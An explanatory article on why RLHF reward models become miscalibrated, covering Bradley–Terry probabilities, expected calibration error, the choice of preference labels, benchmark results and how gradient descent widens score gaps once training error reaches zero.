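# Why reward models become miscalibrated: label noise, cyclic preferences and low training error

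## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers cannot ask a person to judge every response that a language model produces during training, so they have people compare a limited number of responses, train a reward model on those comparisons, and use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

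A reward model's scores for two responses imply a probability that a person will prefer one over the other. The model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often people actually make those choices. Miscalibration may come from wrong or inconsistent labels, from preferences that form a cycle, or from training that fits the data so closely that the model makes almost no errors on it but gives wrong probabilities on new data. Judging between these causes requires an exact definition of calibration, including whose choices the probabilities refer to.

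### From comparisons to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered its comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted in writing with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a label records only which reply the crowdworker chose.

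To get from wins to scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. Each contestant has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

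where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the score gap. A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 4 means 98%. Put differently, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Training adjusts the model so as to lower its average log-loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

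The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when the order is reversed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes training with this loss as logistic regression on score differences.

In principle, minimizing this loss produces calibrated probabilities on its own. If 80% of people prefer A to B and the score gap is Δ, the expected loss is −0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(Δ) is 0.8, at a gap of about 1.39. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as standard the general result that expected log-loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

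The expected 80% is hard to learn because it never appears in the training data, which usually contains only one label for the pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings, where one study compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million match-ups, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in a single comparison, so the model has to estimate its score from what the response has in common with others.

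The formula and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no preference probability. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. An application that needs such a probability, for instance to decide whether a response is safe to release, must convert scores into probabilities in a further step.

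Sun and colleagues offer one interpretation of the probability. Each response has a fixed true value, but an annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and chooses whichever response then looks better. If annotators are drawn at random, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model instead. On this interpretation, a probability of 80% for A means that four in five annotators drawn at random would choose A. Using the same distribution for every prompt is a strong assumption, because it means the biases vary as much on easy prompts as on contentious ones.

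### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. A reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses, and its confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability. If a calibrated model has 80% confidence on each of 100 pairs, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 80 of them.

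Hardly any two pairs receive exactly the same probability, so in practice one sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares averages within each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | observed frequency in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. In a sample of 100 pairs, for example, a model gives a probability of 0.9 on 60 pairs and is right on 48 of them (80%). It gives 0.6 on the other 40 and is right on 24 (60%). The 0.9 bin is off by 0.1 and the 0.6 bin is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The model is overconfident in the 0.9 bin, but the ECE alone doesn't show this because it discards the sign of each difference.

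An ECE of 0.06 is also not as bad as it looks, because the sample is so small. If the true frequencies had been exactly 0.9 and 0.6, chance alone would still have produced an ECE of about 0.04 on average with 60 and 40 pairs. Small test sets make any model look miscalibrated in this way. To get better statistics, Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their data for a calibration study, compared with 5% for their standard test set.

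A reliability diagram plots each bin separately, as a point or a bar, instead of combining the bins into a single number. The horizontal axis is the predicted probability and the vertical axis is the observed frequency. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Above a predicted probability of one half, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, one point is on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6) and the other is below it at (0.9, 0.8). Guo and colleagues note that the plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may involve only a handful of pairs. Bai and colleagues drew a variant with the score gap Δ on the horizontal axis and the curve 1/(1 + e^−Δ) in place of the diagonal.

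Preference datasets usually store the winning response first in each pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) shows that this ordering distorts calibration measurements that use the model's probability that the first response wins as its confidence. Every prediction above 0.5 is correct by definition and every prediction below 0.5 is wrong, so the observed accuracy in a bin can only be 100% or 0%. A model can then reach zero calibration error only by predicting every winner with complete certainty.

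This mistake raises the ECE on the 100 pairs from 0.06 to 0.22. The 60 pairs at 0.9 split into 48 at 0.9, all counted as "correct", and 12 at 0.1, all counted as "wrong". The 40 pairs at 0.6 split in the same way into 24 at 0.6 and 16 at 0.4. Most of the new ECE comes from these 40 pairs, which were perfectly calibrated.

Evaluators can break the link between position and outcome by shuffling the order of each pair at random or, as Shen and colleagues do, by entering each pair twice, once in each order. They then count how often the first response wins. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence, which gives the same ECE but confines the diagram to the range from 0.5 to 1. A published ECE for a reward model is hard to interpret unless the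 paper states which of these conventions it follows.

### Accuracy is a separate property

Shen and colleagues also note that a trivial predictor can have an ECE of zero. A reward model that gives every response the same score is useless for ranking responses but perfectly calibrated. It assigns 50% to every pair, and when the data includes each pair in both orders, the first response wins half the time.

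The reverse case matters more here. Multiplying all scores by ten keeps the sign of each score gap, so the model orders every pair as before and its accuracy stays the same. The probabilities do change, often drastically, because they depend on the exponential of the gap. The table shows the effect of multiplying and dividing the scores by ten for the 100 pairs above.

| Scores | Probability on the 60 pairs (48 right) | Probability on the 40 pairs (24 right) | Accuracy | ECE |
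|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 72% | 0.06 |
| Multiplied by 10 | above 0.999 | 0.98 | 72% | 0.27 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 72% | 0.18 |

Multiplying the score gaps makes the model grossly overconfident, and dividing them makes it underconfident, but the original and both rescaled versions have the same accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for miscalibration, uses this property by dividing all score gaps by one constant chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

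### Calibrated to whose choice?

Evaluators compare reward models with at least three kinds of preference label, and the same probability can be right for one kind and wrong for another.

The label that best fits the Bradley–Terry derivation is the next judgment from a single annotator drawn from some population. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the calibrated prediction is 0.7. But many datasets keep only the majority label. With a large panel, the majority label for this pair is A every time, so a model that predicts 0.7 on many such pairs is right on all of them and looks badly underconfident. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration to the majority is theoretically unsound on tasks where people inherently disagree. It proposes measures that compare a prediction with the full spread of human answers on each item.

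A benchmark may instead use a curated label, settled by experts or an answer key. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark where the model scores four responses, one of which is labeled the best. It converted the scores into probabilities by dividing each exponentiated score by the sum of all four exponentiated scores, then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were the benchmark's choice. This tests calibration to the benchmark's top choice among four responses, rather than to how often people choose one response over another. The paper also proves that a model can be calibrated on the top choice without being calibrated on pairs, and vice versa.

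Anthropic's reward models show how much the targets can differ. Anthropic trained them on comparisons by crowdworkers, whom Bai and colleagues did not expect to check facts to any great extent. On a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, labelled by researchers, the largest model was right 86% of the time but made a few errors with high confidence. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The response the researchers labelled better admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The model scored the fluent response far higher. Many crowdworkers might well have preferred it too, in which case the model's probability was wrong for the curated label but roughly right for its own annotators. Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, that the text was unlike anything in the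 training data because a human had written it, and the example does not show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, so probabilities that fit one group's choices will generally not fit the other's.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target human population when a language model stands in for human annotators. Even with the population specified, calibration only requires the judge's errors to average out across all pairs with the same predicted probability, not within each type of response. Suppose a judge gives its favoured response a probability of 0.7 in many pairs, and people agree with its choice in 60% of the pairs where that response is long and 80% of those where it is short. If the two groups are equally large, people agree 70% of the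 time overall, so the judge is calibrated at 0.7. A reward model trained on its output could still learn to overrate length.

### Two other uses of the word

A "calibrated reward" can also mean a response's win rate against other responses that a reference model would give to the same prompt, as in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025). If a response scores higher than 90 out of 100 such samples, its calibrated reward is 0.9. The reward model's own scores determine the wins, so the calibrated reward measures the response's rank among the samples, and it can be exact even if no human agrees with that ranking.

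People sometimes loosely call a reward model miscalibrated when it favours responses that humans dislike. That problem is low accuracy, or a mismatch between the target population and the people who supplied the labels. It often accompanies wrong probabilities, but temperature scaling, for example, cannot fix it. Below, calibration means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

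### Why it matters when scores become rewards

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best response unchanged. This holds for a system that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. In its standard form, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. In the solution given by Balashankar and colleagues, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β).

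If two responses start out equally likely, with a score gap of 1.39 and β equal to 1, ideal training makes the higher-scoring one four times as likely as the other. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that ratio to about a million to one without changing the ranking. A developer could undo this distortion by making β ten times larger. The argument from order alone fails when the distortion differs between prompts or between regions of the score range, because no choice of β can undo it. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a training method that uses reward values to reshape the whole distribution over candidate responses. It acknowledges that this method is more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only pairwise order, but leaves the stress tests for a complete study.

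*SWE-RM* (2025) makes a related argument for software agents. Its scores estimate the probability that a single attempt at a programming task has succeeded, so they are not pairwise, but the same mechanism applies. Each training step multiplies the reward by the direction in which the model should change. If the reward is systematically too high at some score level, the step multiplies that error by the direction too. The paper therefore concludes that a calibrated reward does not systematically bias the expected update. This also requires the remaining errors at each score level to be unrelated to the direction of the step, and the example of the long and short responses shows how that condition can fail.

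Calibration also lets developers interpret a rising reward. Bai and colleagues reason that if the scores are calibrated, a given gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new model. They limit this claim to responses like those in the training data and to scores within the range they had checked, and they report significant failures as training pushed towards much higher scores.

There is little direct evidence that better calibration produces better language models, and Thies and colleagues list the question as one still to investigate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closest to a test. It trained a small language model on questions with an answer key, using an automated judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across the 25,600 answers sampled in each run, the better-calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of another judge built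 on the same underlying model, even though the answers changed during training. Its average reward also never rose above the true accuracy of the answers. The language model gained less than one might expect from these figures, because the judge's advantage in ranking answers affected only a minority of the training updates.

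## How well calibrated are reward models in practice?

Reported calibration errors for reward models range from under 3% to about 27%. These figures come from different test data, kinds of label and ways of turning scores into probabilities, so each needs to be read alongside its method.

### Anthropic's held-out comparisons

In the best-known test, from 2022, Anthropic plotted its reward models' accuracy against the score gap between two responses, using held-out comparisons made by crowdworkers. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

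This test closely fits the Bradley–Terry definition because each label is one person's judgment, and the people come from the same pool that labeled the training data. It also needs only one label per pair. If a model assigns a 70% probability to one response in each of 1,000 pairs, those 1,000 labels are enough to estimate how often people prefer that response to within about three percentage points.

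The conditions were favourable, though, because the models typically saw each training comparison only once and the test responses came from the same language models as the training responses. The researchers found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. This drop doesn't prove miscalibration, since two good responses tend to have similar scores and a calibrated model should then predict something near 50%. But the data contained few high-scoring responses, which are the kind that reinforcement learning goes on to produce.

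Balashankar and colleagues later trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data and concluded that reward models are "typically miscalibrated". They used the other sense of calibration described above, comparing scores with ranks among sampled responses. Their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because it doesn't show whether the model predicts human choices correctly.

### Tests on public benchmarks

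More recent studies mostly use public benchmarks, where both the responses and the labels may differ from those in the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) is the closest in method to Anthropic's test. It compares four methods for building reward models that estimate the uncertainty of their own scores. The researchers trained the models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons labeled using AI feedback, and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, entering each pair in both orders. The ECE was below 0.1 for all four methods, with base language models of both 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

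The researchers rejected any training settings that gave these models an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, so the result shows what careful selection can achieve rather than how well calibrated a typical reward model is. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they were more certain. The paper also describes larger models as overconfident, but it uses a different criterion there, counting a prediction as confident if the uncertainty ranges around the two scores do not overlap.

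Thies and colleagues tested far more models, covering every reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that was trained with Bradley–Terry. They pooled the probabilities for all four responses to each prompt into ten equal-width bins and excluded the "Ties" category, where more than one response can be correct.

Models with a lower ECE generally scored higher on the leaderboard, but the two rankings did not match exactly. The correlation was strongest in the benchmark's Focus category, which tests whether a model can spot off-topic responses, and in Safety. It was weakest in Math and in Precise Instruction Following, where a response must obey constraints that a program can check. The paper suggests that quality in Focus and Safety is a matter of degree, which a model's confidence can track, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

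Part of the correlation with accuracy may follow from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose two models assign 90% probability to their top-ranked response on every prompt, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 88%. The second has the lower calibration error, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones. The paper charts the ECE of only the ten best-calibrated models, so it doesn't show how badly calibrated the rest of the leaderboard is.

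*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports some of the largest differences in calibration between models. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of giving a single score. A refined version also trains on labels that mark responses as bad (ratings 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). On RewardBench, the paper reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for the Qwen-2.5-32B baseline, 10.6% for its own model and 5.2% for the refined version.

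These figures are probably about quality ratings rather than pairwise preferences. The researchers added up the rating probabilities within each of three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified. The accuracies support this reading, since the refined version is well ahead of the unrefined one in the calibration test (90.9% to 81.0%) but slightly behind on RewardBench's ordinary pairwise test (88.9% to 91.3%). The refined version also had an advantage in the calibration test because it had trained on the same kind of labels. The baseline is named after the underlying language model, not the Bradley–Terry reward model that the researchers trained for other experiments. The 26.7% should therefore not be taken as the calibration error of a standard reward model.

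*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest ECE, 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, another open reward model. Both figures are for the medium difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models favour correct responses over merely stylish ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues trained their model on 186,000 examples of users reacting to a chatbot's responses, which a language model had sorted into four levels of satisfaction. The model's score is the expected level, a number between 1 and 4.

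The researchers converted score gaps to probabilities with Platt scaling, which uses the formula σ(a × gap + b). They fitted the constants a and b on half of the benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. The paper also reports that about half of the predictions had a gap above 0.2, and that 87% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so the predictions with smaller gaps must have been correct roughly 67% to 70% of the time. The plain Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of at most 55% for those smaller gaps. Without the fitting, the model would therefore be underconfident by at least 12 points on about half of the pairs.

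The model was not trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so this is not a defect in it. But the 2.76% applies to the scores combined with the fitted formula, and a developer who uses the scores as rewards would normally leave the formula out.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | What the labels record | How scores become probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | One crowdworker's choice between two responses | Bradley–Terry formula | Very well calibrated on helpfulness, slightly underconfident on the mixture |
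| *RewardUQ* | The better of two responses on RewardBench | Bradley–Terry formula, after selecting settings by ECE | ECE below 10% |
| Thies and colleagues | The best of four responses on RewardBench 2 | Each score's share of the total for four responses | Lower ECE in more accurate models |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality level: bad, normal or good | Sums of rating probabilities | ECE 10.6%, refined version 5.2% |
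| Peng and colleagues | The better of two responses on RM-Bench | Formula with two fitted constants | ECE 2.8% |

Measured calibration depends most on the labels. Suppose a reward model assigns a 75% probability to the higher-scoring response in each of a set of pairs, and three in four ordinary annotators agree with it. The model is then perfectly calibrated to those annotators. But benchmark builders want pairs whose answers are as certain as possible, and on such pairs the higher-scoring response might match the benchmark label 95% of the time. The same predictions would then have an ECE of 0.20, all from underconfidence. Multiplying the score gaps by about 2.7 would remove this error, but the model would then predict 95% where only 75% of ordinary annotators agree. Fitting constants on a benchmark can have this effect, so a low ECE after fitting may come with worse calibration to ordinary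 annotators.

ECE also depends on how many responses are compared. Suppose a reward model gives its top-ranked response a 90% probability of being the best, and that response is the best 80% of the time. With two responses, the ECE is 0.10. With four, suppose the other three each get 3.3% and are each the best 6.7% of the time. The top-ranked responses make up a quarter of the pooled predictions and are off by 10 points, while the rest are off by 3.3 points. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.05, half the figure for pairs, although the model is just as overconfident about its top-ranked response.

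Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to one set of pairs and is right on 88% of them, then gives 88% confidence to an equally large set and is right on 82%. A single bin from 80% to 90% would show no error, but splitting it at 85% would show an error of 6 points in each half.

The conversion from scores to probabilities is not always clear. The formula in the appendix to the RewardBench 2 study divides each raw score by the sum of the four raw scores, without exponentiating them first. Reward scores can be negative, so this could produce negative probabilities, and Thies and colleagues probably meant the exponentiated version. The two versions would give different ECE values for the same model.

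Another problem is that a model that rates responses from 1 to 9 can give two responses the same rating. If each response has an even chance of a 5 or a 6, each wins 25% of the time and they tie 50% of the time. Turning these ratings into a pairwise probability therefore requires a rule for counting ties.

Fitting can also break the symmetry between the two responses. Swapping them should turn a probability of p into 1 − p, but Platt scaling guarantees this only when b is zero. If b is 0.4 and the two responses have identical scores, whichever is listed first gets a 60% probability of being preferred. Other fitting methods change the predictions more freely. Because open reward models might be overconfident, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sorted half of each dataset into bins and replaced the predictions in each bin with the observed frequency. The corrected probabilities matched the observed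 frequencies better on both datasets tested, but they too no longer follow from the model's scores alone.

A model that hardly distinguishes between pairs may also have a low ECE, like the one described earlier that gives every response the same score. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models for individual reasoning steps, uses the Brier score alongside the ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted response wins and 0 if it loses. For the 100 pairs in the earlier example, the original model has an ECE of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.198. The model that gives every response the same score has an ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score of 0.25. A drawback of the Brier score is that even a perfectly calibrated model usually scores above zero, because the score also rises when the outcomes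 themselves are uncertain.

### Few tests use repeated human labels

With one label per pair, researchers can check whether a model's 70% predictions are right on average, but not whether they are right for each pair. People might prefer the favored response 50% of the time in half of those pairs and 90% of the time in the other half. Checking individual pairs requires several people to judge each one, and few published tests of reward models have such data. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict how preferences are distributed, notes that most existing datasets have too few labels per pair for reliable estimates. It instead uses labels from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, including ten for each of 5,000 training prompts. The variation in Gemini's answers across repeated attempts may not match how much people disagree.

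*CHARM* (2025) uses human preferences at the level of whole chatbots. It compares the win rates implied by reward scores with those from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

In the closest work, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward functions and let each one vote for the response it scores higher. The set is calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. This is stricter than the usual definition of calibration. They report that their sets have a lower mean squared error than the best possible single reward function.

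That result does not show that an ordinary reward model is badly calibrated, because the comparison counts only which response a single function prefers. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the closest possible prediction is then 100%, for a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model that gives A a probability of 70% would have no error on that pair, but the comparison ignores that probability.

Even with repeated labels, a small panel makes good predictions look worse than they are. If 70% of people prefer one response and researchers ask five annotators, the share in the panel varies by chance, so a prediction of exactly 70% has an average squared error of 0.042. Halpern and colleagues point out that the error measured on a finite panel is therefore a biased estimate of the true error.

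## Can a model with almost no training error be badly calibrated?

Yes, a reward model can put every training pair in the right order and still give badly wrong probabilities for new pairs, and ordinary training makes this more likely. Expected loss can rise while training error, training loss and training ECE all fall to zero. Training error is the share of training pairs in the wrong order, so it depends only on the sign of each score gap. Training loss is the average log-loss on the same pairs, so it also depends on the size of the gap. Training ECE is the calibration error measured on those pairs. Expected loss is the average log-loss on new pairs from the same source, which developers estimate on held-out data.

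### Why the score gaps keep widening

Suppose a reward model already orders every training pair correctly. Doubling all its scores doubles the gap between the two responses in each pair, which lowers the loss on every pair. Doubling the scores again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of scores minimises it. The training error stays at zero however large the scores become.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the model in small steps that lower the loss. For a correctly ordered pair, widening the gap lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(gap), so that pair's contribution to each step is toward a wider gap. The rate is only 0.01 at 99% confidence, but it never reaches zero.

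Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads for linear models. In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response, and the score gap is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between two responses' features. If some choice of weights orders every training pair correctly, the weights after t steps are

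w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that puts the winner at least 1 point ahead in every training pair, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The smallest training gap therefore grows like log t. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it, which multiplies the odds by ten, and the training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

The model scores new pairs with the same weights. If ŵ puts a new pair in the wrong order, its gap also grows like log t, but in the wrong direction, so its loss grows like log t too. One such pair in the validation set makes the validation loss grow without limit.

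Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with an image-recognition network trained without regularisation, that is, with no penalty on large weights. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, training error fell from 4% to 0% and training loss from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error also fell, from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. If the misclassified images account for nearly all of the final validation loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 500,000.

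The paper interprets this result as the model becoming more extreme, not worse, and recommends using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training. This is sensible for someone who only needs a ranking, but it gives the wrong stopping point for someone who needs the probabilities or will use the scores as rewards.

The theorem applies only if the model can order all the training pairs correctly, which contradictory labels or a preference cycle can prevent, and if nothing, such as a regularisation penalty or early stopping, limits the growth of the weights. The proof covers linear models and a few special cases of deeper networks. The direction ŵ depends on using plain gradient descent. In a small experiment, the optimiser Adam also reached zero training error, but its weights pointed in a different direction. The theorem gives a reason to expect widening gaps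 in a whole language model trained as a reward model, but only experiments can show whether they occur.

### How the training pairs and the new pairs come apart

Suppose a reward model correctly orders all training pairs and 75% of new pairs. For simplicity, assume that every score gap is the same size and that training only widens it.

| Size of gap | Confidence | Training loss | Training ECE | Held-out loss | Held-out ECE |
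|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 38% | 0.60 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.288 | 25% | 0.56 | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 12% | 0.63 | 13% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 2% | 1.02 | 23% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 2.00 | 25% |

Training error is 0% and held-out accuracy is 75% in every row. At a gap of 1.1, the model is perfectly calibrated on new pairs but badly underconfident on the training pairs, where it is always right with only 75% confidence. The training loss depends only on the training pairs, so gradient descent keeps widening the gap, which corrects the underconfidence on those pairs but makes the model overconfident on new ones. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the same process as typical of deep learning: once the model separates the training set well, it has to make very confident predictions to keep its calibration error on that set small.

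As confidence approaches 100% on every pair, the ECE on any set of pairs approaches the error rate on that set, which is 0% for the training pairs and 25% for the new ones. In real models the gaps vary in size, and pairs with small gaps take longer to approach 100% confidence, but the limit is the same.

Widening gaps can improve calibration, as they do between the first and second rows, where they correct underconfidence. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a study of efficient training methods, notes that for image classifiers, growing gaps imply worse calibration only where confidence rises without a matching rise in correctness. When a model has no training error left to remove, most further widening has this effect, although held-out accuracy may still rise slowly, as it did for Soudry and colleagues.

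*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that training indefinitely does not restore calibration in linear models with more parameters than examples, even when a logistic model generated the data. As gradient descent continues, the expected loss grows without bound and the calibration error stays above some positive constant. If gradient descent stops early at a suitable point, the model is well calibrated given enough data. A Bradley–Terry reward model with linear scores is a model of this kind.

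### What happens in neural networks

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured both sides of the table in real networks. They start from a simple inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + | test ECE − training ECE |

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so only the experimental findings about the two terms are interesting.

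The main task was to tell cars from trucks in small synthetic images, drawn from a set of five million. The researchers trained one network for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. They trained another for the same number of steps, but with 10,000 new images in each pass, so it never saw an image twice. For roughly the first thousand steps, the first network's training and test ECE both stayed below 0.05, even while its test error was still above 20%. Test ECE then rose, and by about step 4,000 it was almost as high as test error, while training error and training ECE were close to zero. By then the network put most test images in the top confidence bin. The second network's test ECE stayed low throughout training.

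Across eight more networks, trained on between 500 and 10,000 images, final test ECE increased linearly with test error. Across several architectures, the calibration generalisation gap (test ECE minus training ECE) was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap (test error minus training error). Training ECE stayed near zero in nearly all settings, even for networks that still made many training errors.

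If both regularities carry over to reward models, the gap between a reward model's training and held-out error gives a rough upper limit on its ECE. For a model with 28% held-out error, the ECE should be no more than about 2% if its training error is 26%, but could be anywhere up to about 25% if its training error is 3%. Carrell and colleagues state both regularities informally and say that neither is universal. Their evidence also comes from images, where nearly every example has one right answer.

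Later experiments also show that training ECE is nearly useless as a warning. In *ESD*, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) show a network whose training ECE approaches zero while its test ECE rises. They conclude that adding a miscalibration penalty to the training loss does little good if it is computed on the same examples, because those examples have almost no miscalibration left to penalise. They therefore set aside 10% of the training data to compute the penalty. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), image classifiers trained with the Muon optimiser reached a training ECE close to zero while their test ECE remained high.

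### Fine-tuned language models

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so they might behave differently from an image network trained from scratch. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

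When Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, one of the four question sets, its expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out questions reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Two image classifiers showed the same pattern, so starting from a pretrained language model did not prevent it in Llama3-8B.

Xie and colleagues also tracked individual examples in an image network, splitting the images by whether the network's confidence on them was high or low early in training. With further training, average confidence on the low-confidence group rose until it nearly matched that of the other group. The probabilities therefore lost most of the early difference in confidence, which is useful information about particular examples.

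Overconfidence after further training is common in language models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports it in several post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. But post-training mixes several methods and kinds of data, so this is weaker evidence about memorised training sets than the early and late measurements in a single run. All of these tests use questions with an answer key, so they don't establish whether reward models reach the same state during real training on human comparisons.

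### What a low loss on new pairs guarantees

Small training loss guarantees nothing about calibration, but small expected loss does. Let p be the true probability that a person prefers the first response in a pair, and q the model's prediction. The lowest achievable expected log-loss comes from predicting p for every pair. It is above zero whenever people's choices vary. Let δ be the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds this minimum, measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Then

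ECE ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof starts with a single pair, where the excess loss from predicting q instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. By Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. The average of |p − q| over all pairs is then at most √(δ/2), because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. ECE cannot exceed this average, because grouping pairs by their predicted probability lets errors in opposite directions cancel but never adds any.

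An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore means ECE is at most 10%, and an excess of 0.005 means it is at most 5%. In the table above, if people split 75 to 25 on every new pair, the minimum loss is 0.562. At a gap of 2, the model's loss is 0.065 above that minimum, so the bound on ECE is 18%, while the true ECE is 13%.

The bound's weakness is that δ is hard to measure. Held-out loss is easy to compute, but the minimum possible loss depends on how divided people are on each pair, which nobody can determine from one label per pair. A held-out loss of 0.56 could therefore be the minimum or well above it.

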